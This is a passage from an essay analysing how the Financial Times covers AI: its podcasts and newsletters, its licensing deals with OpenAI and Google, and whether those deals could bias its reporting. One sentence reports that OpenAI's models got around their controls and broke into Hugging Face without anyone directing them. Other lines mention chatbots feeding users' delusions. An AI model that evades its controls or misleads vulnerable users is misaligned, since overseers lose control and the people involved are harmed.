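The podcast's list has 38 episodes from the start of 2025 to the AI Labs episode on Meta, excluding trailers and promotions for other shows. Going by the titles and notes, about 20 were mainly about AI. Nine of those were about competition between AI companies or the money in the industry, and six were about people's relationships with chatbots. Two were about music, and one each covered AI assistants, China and the Israeli army's use of AI to choose targets. None was mainly about humans losing control of AI or about a catastrophe.

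This count is rough, and a podcast that plans its seasons in advance is not representative of a daily newspaper's coverage. The FT's news pages carried the safety-testing story, and in 2026 Murgia wrote a commentary on whether AI's leaders could put aside their rivalry for the common good. Still, the notes to the Anthropic episode of AI Labs treat catastrophic risk as a test of the company's sincerity and business plan. They mention a new model "claimed to be so dangerous it can't be released to the public", then raise the question of whether Anthropic can win and still claim to be "the good guys".

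The FT gives much more room to harm to individuals. Artificial Intimacy, a six-part series that Cristina Criddle presented in early 2026, has little to do with suppliers or share prices. In one episode, Criddle speaks to Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son died by suicide after months in a relationship with a chatbot on Character.AI. Another episode is about people who lost their grip on reality during long conversations with chatbots, including a man who was told by ChatGPT that OpenAI considered him a threat. The series also covers benefits, as in the case of a widower who became much less lonely after he got a talking robot.

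Military AI is one topic on which the FT's writers discuss human control directly. The Innovator's *Focus On AI* describes a 17 March column by Sarah O'Connor, who writes about employment for the FT. O'Connor thought it made sense that people turn to the idea of a human making the final decision in riskier settings. The Innovator's heading for the discussion was "The Illusion of Human Control", which suggests that she doubted the idea works as well as people hope.

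### What Murgia wanted the coverage to do

In February 2023, soon after becoming AI editor, Murgia told Sarah Scire of Nieman Lab, a Harvard publication about journalism, that her job was to break news and explain how AI works, how industries would apply it and what the "ripple effects on business and society" would be. She was particularly interested in AI's effects on daily life, "for better and worse". *How the FT is leading the way by hiring an AI editor* (Roush, 2023) reprinted her description of the job.

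She also expected AI to spread into other reporters' subjects, as cloud computing had. Colleagues covering media and education had already come to her with ideas. She hoped to work with bureaus around the world to show how people in different countries were adopting the technology.

In the same interview, published as *Meet the first-ever artificial intelligence editor at the Financial Times* (Scire, 2023), she said she wanted AI to seem less like magic to readers and more like "a tool that they can wield". This suits a newspaper for decision makers very well because it puts the reader in charge. It also discourages reporters from repeating a company's mystique. But it fits some of the later news badly, such as when OpenAI's models got around their controls and broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, although nobody was using them for that purpose.

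Murgia's book *Code Dependent* looks beyond the business of AI to its effects on ordinary people, including the low-paid workers who label data for it. She told Publishers Weekly (2024) that these workers had jobs but were not sharing in the wealth they helped create. She wanted readers to ask whether society should allow crime-predicting algorithms or technology that selects targets in war, and how to hold the makers of such technology to account. She approaches these policy questions through the people affected, whereas the FT's AI Act story started with the negotiations in Brussels. Now that she runs the desk, she has more opportunity to combine the two approaches.

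### The AI Shift and The State of AI

The FT launched two newsletters about AI within a fortnight in the autumn of 2025. It has not announced either as a replacement for #techFT, but they are the most similar of its recent newsletters.

The AI Shift newsletter is about work. *FT is launching an AI newsletter* (Roush, 2025) reported the launch on 23 October. John Burn-Murdoch, the FT's chief data reporter, and O'Connor write it every Thursday for premium subscribers. Its reporting, new data and charts are meant to show what is and isn't working as organisations adopt AI.

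Neither Burn-Murdoch nor O'Connor is a technology reporter. They had previously worked together on a story about globalisation and small towns that won the 2018 Orwell Prize for Exposing Britain's Social Evils. This background should make them more interested in wages and jobs than in which lab has the best model. Burn-Murdoch said there were "strong claims being made on both sides" about AI and jobs, and promised to find the signal in the noise. O'Connor hoped to learn from readers how AI was changing their professions, according to InPublishing's *FT launches new weekly newsletter*. That could be a good source of stories, though premium FT subscribers are not typical workers.

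Roush (2025), in *FT and MIT Tech Review partner on AI newsletter*, reported that correspondents from the FT and MIT Technology Review, an American technology magazine, would write The State of AI together. It was to come out every Monday from 3 November 2025, and subscribers to either publication could read it on that publication's website. Its subject was wider, with announced topics ranging from the race between the United States and China to the environmental and ethical limits of AI, and contributions from reporters on markets, energy and defence.

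Brooke Masters, the FT's US managing editor, said the partnership would explain how AI was "transforming geopolitics, business, and more". The FT offered its knowledge of governments and markets, and the magazine offered its knowledge of the technology. A joint newsletter also gives readers a second newsroom's judgement alongside the FT's, which #techFT could do only by linking to other outlets.

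### The deals with OpenAI and Google

The FT sells its journalism to some of the AI companies it covers. On 29 April 2024 it announced a licensing deal with OpenAI, the first by a British publisher. OpenAI's *We're bringing the Financial Times' world-class journalism to ChatGPT* (2024) says ChatGPT would show users summaries and quotes from FT articles, with credit and links. OpenAI could also use FT journalism to improve its models, and the two companies would develop AI products for FT readers.

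The Benton Institute's *The Financial Times and OpenAI strike content licensing deal* (2024) adds that the training material came from the FT's archive. ChatGPT could also draw on published stories in real time to answer questions, according to Nieman Lab's *The Financial Times inks new licensing deal with OpenAI* (2024). Earlier that year, the FT had bought ChatGPT Enterprise for all its employees.

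John Ridding, then the FT's chief executive, said it was right for AI platforms to pay publishers. He also valued being "inside the development loop" as people found new ways to get news. The companies did not disclose the price.

The FT's next deal with a big consumer AI company was with Google. *Google promises 'more focused deals' with news publishers* (Tobitt, 2026) reported that Jon Slade, Ridding's successor, announced it at a London conference on 11 February 2026. Google would use FT journalism in a series of AI pilot projects, and Slade admitted he did not know exactly where they would lead. The FT was already a Google partner. FT Strategies, the FT's consultancy, lists it among the publishers in Google News Showcase, an older programme that pays for news.

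More details came out in August, mostly from unnamed people in the industry. Ponsford (2026) reported in *The prisoner's dilemma* that Google's AI deals with British publishers ran for two years and included non-disclosure agreements and promises not to sue. The FT was earning single-figure millions a year. Google described the programme as payment for enhanced rights to content and special ways of delivering it.

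That is small compared with the FT group's 2025 revenue of £566 million, which Tobitt reported, but licensing existing articles costs little. If the Google deal brought in £5 million at almost no cost, it would add less than 1 per cent to revenue and nearly 10 per cent to that year's operating profit, not counting the OpenAI money.

The FT also licenses articles to companies that want to search them with private AI systems. The Publisher Newsletter quotes Slade as saying the FT has "much more control" over this business. These licences raise less conflict, since a bank that buys one is not usually the subject of the FT's AI coverage.

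### Slade on licensing and theft

Slade explained his position at Press Gazette's technology conference on 10 September 2026. The fullest account is Tinworth's (2026) live blog, *How the Financial Times is putting audience at the heart*, which carries a warning about possible errors. Slade wanted the FT to be "both the data and the destination", supplying AI companies while still giving people reasons to visit the FT itself. He said there was "a safe way to be a supplier, if we get the terms right", and that the FT's licences let it cut off the live feed if an AI company misused articles or failed to credit them.

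He was much harsher about companies that do not pay. The FT's tools had detected 1.23 million requests in eight hours from one trial account, using many internet addresses and several countries. "That's unlicensed crawling. That's theft," he said, and called for regulation to stop it.

The law on AI scraping is not fully settled. In Digiday's *‘The net is tightening’ on AI scraping*, Matt Rogerson, the FT's head of global public policy, said of the American case Bartz v. Anthropic that a judge might find some uses fair, but that Anthropic still owed $1.5 billion because of how it had obtained the material. Getting past a paywall with a trial account is therefore legally different from training on a page that anyone can read.

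Rogerson had also spoken to British ministers about letting FT readers connect their subscriptions to an AI model of their choice. He wanted publishers to be able to refuse AI uses of their work without disappearing from Google's search results. In June 2026 Britain's competition regulator ruled that publishers should be able to keep their articles out of Google's AI training without losing their place in search. Ponsford warned that the secret deals could make the ruling largely irrelevant if most publishers signed those rights away.

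The FT has also tried to bargain collectively. It belongs to SPUR, a coalition with the BBC, Sky News, the Guardian and the Telegraph that wants shared technical standards and licensing rules, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). But each publisher has a reason to take Google's money in the meantime, as the FT did, because a publisher that refuses alone loses the payment while its competitors collect theirs.

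### Does the money affect the coverage?

The FT's commercial interests could bias its AI coverage for or against AI companies. It may go easier on companies that pay it or be too hard on those that don't. Because it lobbies on AI policy as well as reporting on it, it may also be too sympathetic to publishers in stories about copyright.

The OpenAI announcement offers little reassurance on either point. Ridding promised safeguards for the FT's "content and brand" and said it was committed to human journalism, but the announcement contains no promise about editorial independence. In a separate statement on how the FT would use AI, quoted by Talking Biz News, Khalaf called the models a "prediction engine" that could invent facts and said they made high standards even more important. Those remarks commit the FT to accuracy but don't address how the newsroom handles stories about a business partner.

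The Next Web's *OpenAI to train LLMs on Financial Times content* (2024) disclosed in its first sentence that the FT owned the site. This was good practice because it helped readers judge the article for themselves, but one article by an FT subsidiary doesn't show what the FT discloses in its own stories on OpenAI.

The best evidence against the first worry is that the FT has published stories that embarrass its partners since the deals. A year after signing with OpenAI, it reported the company's cuts to safety testing. Its podcast later said that OpenAI's early lead was "evaporating" and devoted an episode to delusions that ChatGPT had encouraged. Five months after the Google announcement, the FT reported that Google had moved most of the original AlphaFold authors to other work.

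These stories can't prove that the deals had no effect. A newspaper might publish a big scoop about a partner but still drop a smaller story, soften a headline or decide not to pursue a tip without readers knowing. A favourable story wouldn't prove influence either, since OpenAI sometimes deserves favourable coverage.

The podcast's 2025 episode on AI music is a small sign that the newsroom does not simply adopt the company's language on copyright. The episode was called "'Theft machines'?" and attributed the complaint to critics. A year later, Slade used the word "theft" without quotation marks or a question mark.

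A better test would compare the FT's coverage of OpenAI before and after April 2024 with its coverage of Anthropic, which had signed no licensing deals with publishers by August 2026. It would also need to include coverage from a newspaper with no AI deals, because opinion of OpenAI may have changed everywhere for other reasons. The FT was sceptical of both companies in its AI Labs series, but two podcast episodes are far too few to settle the question.
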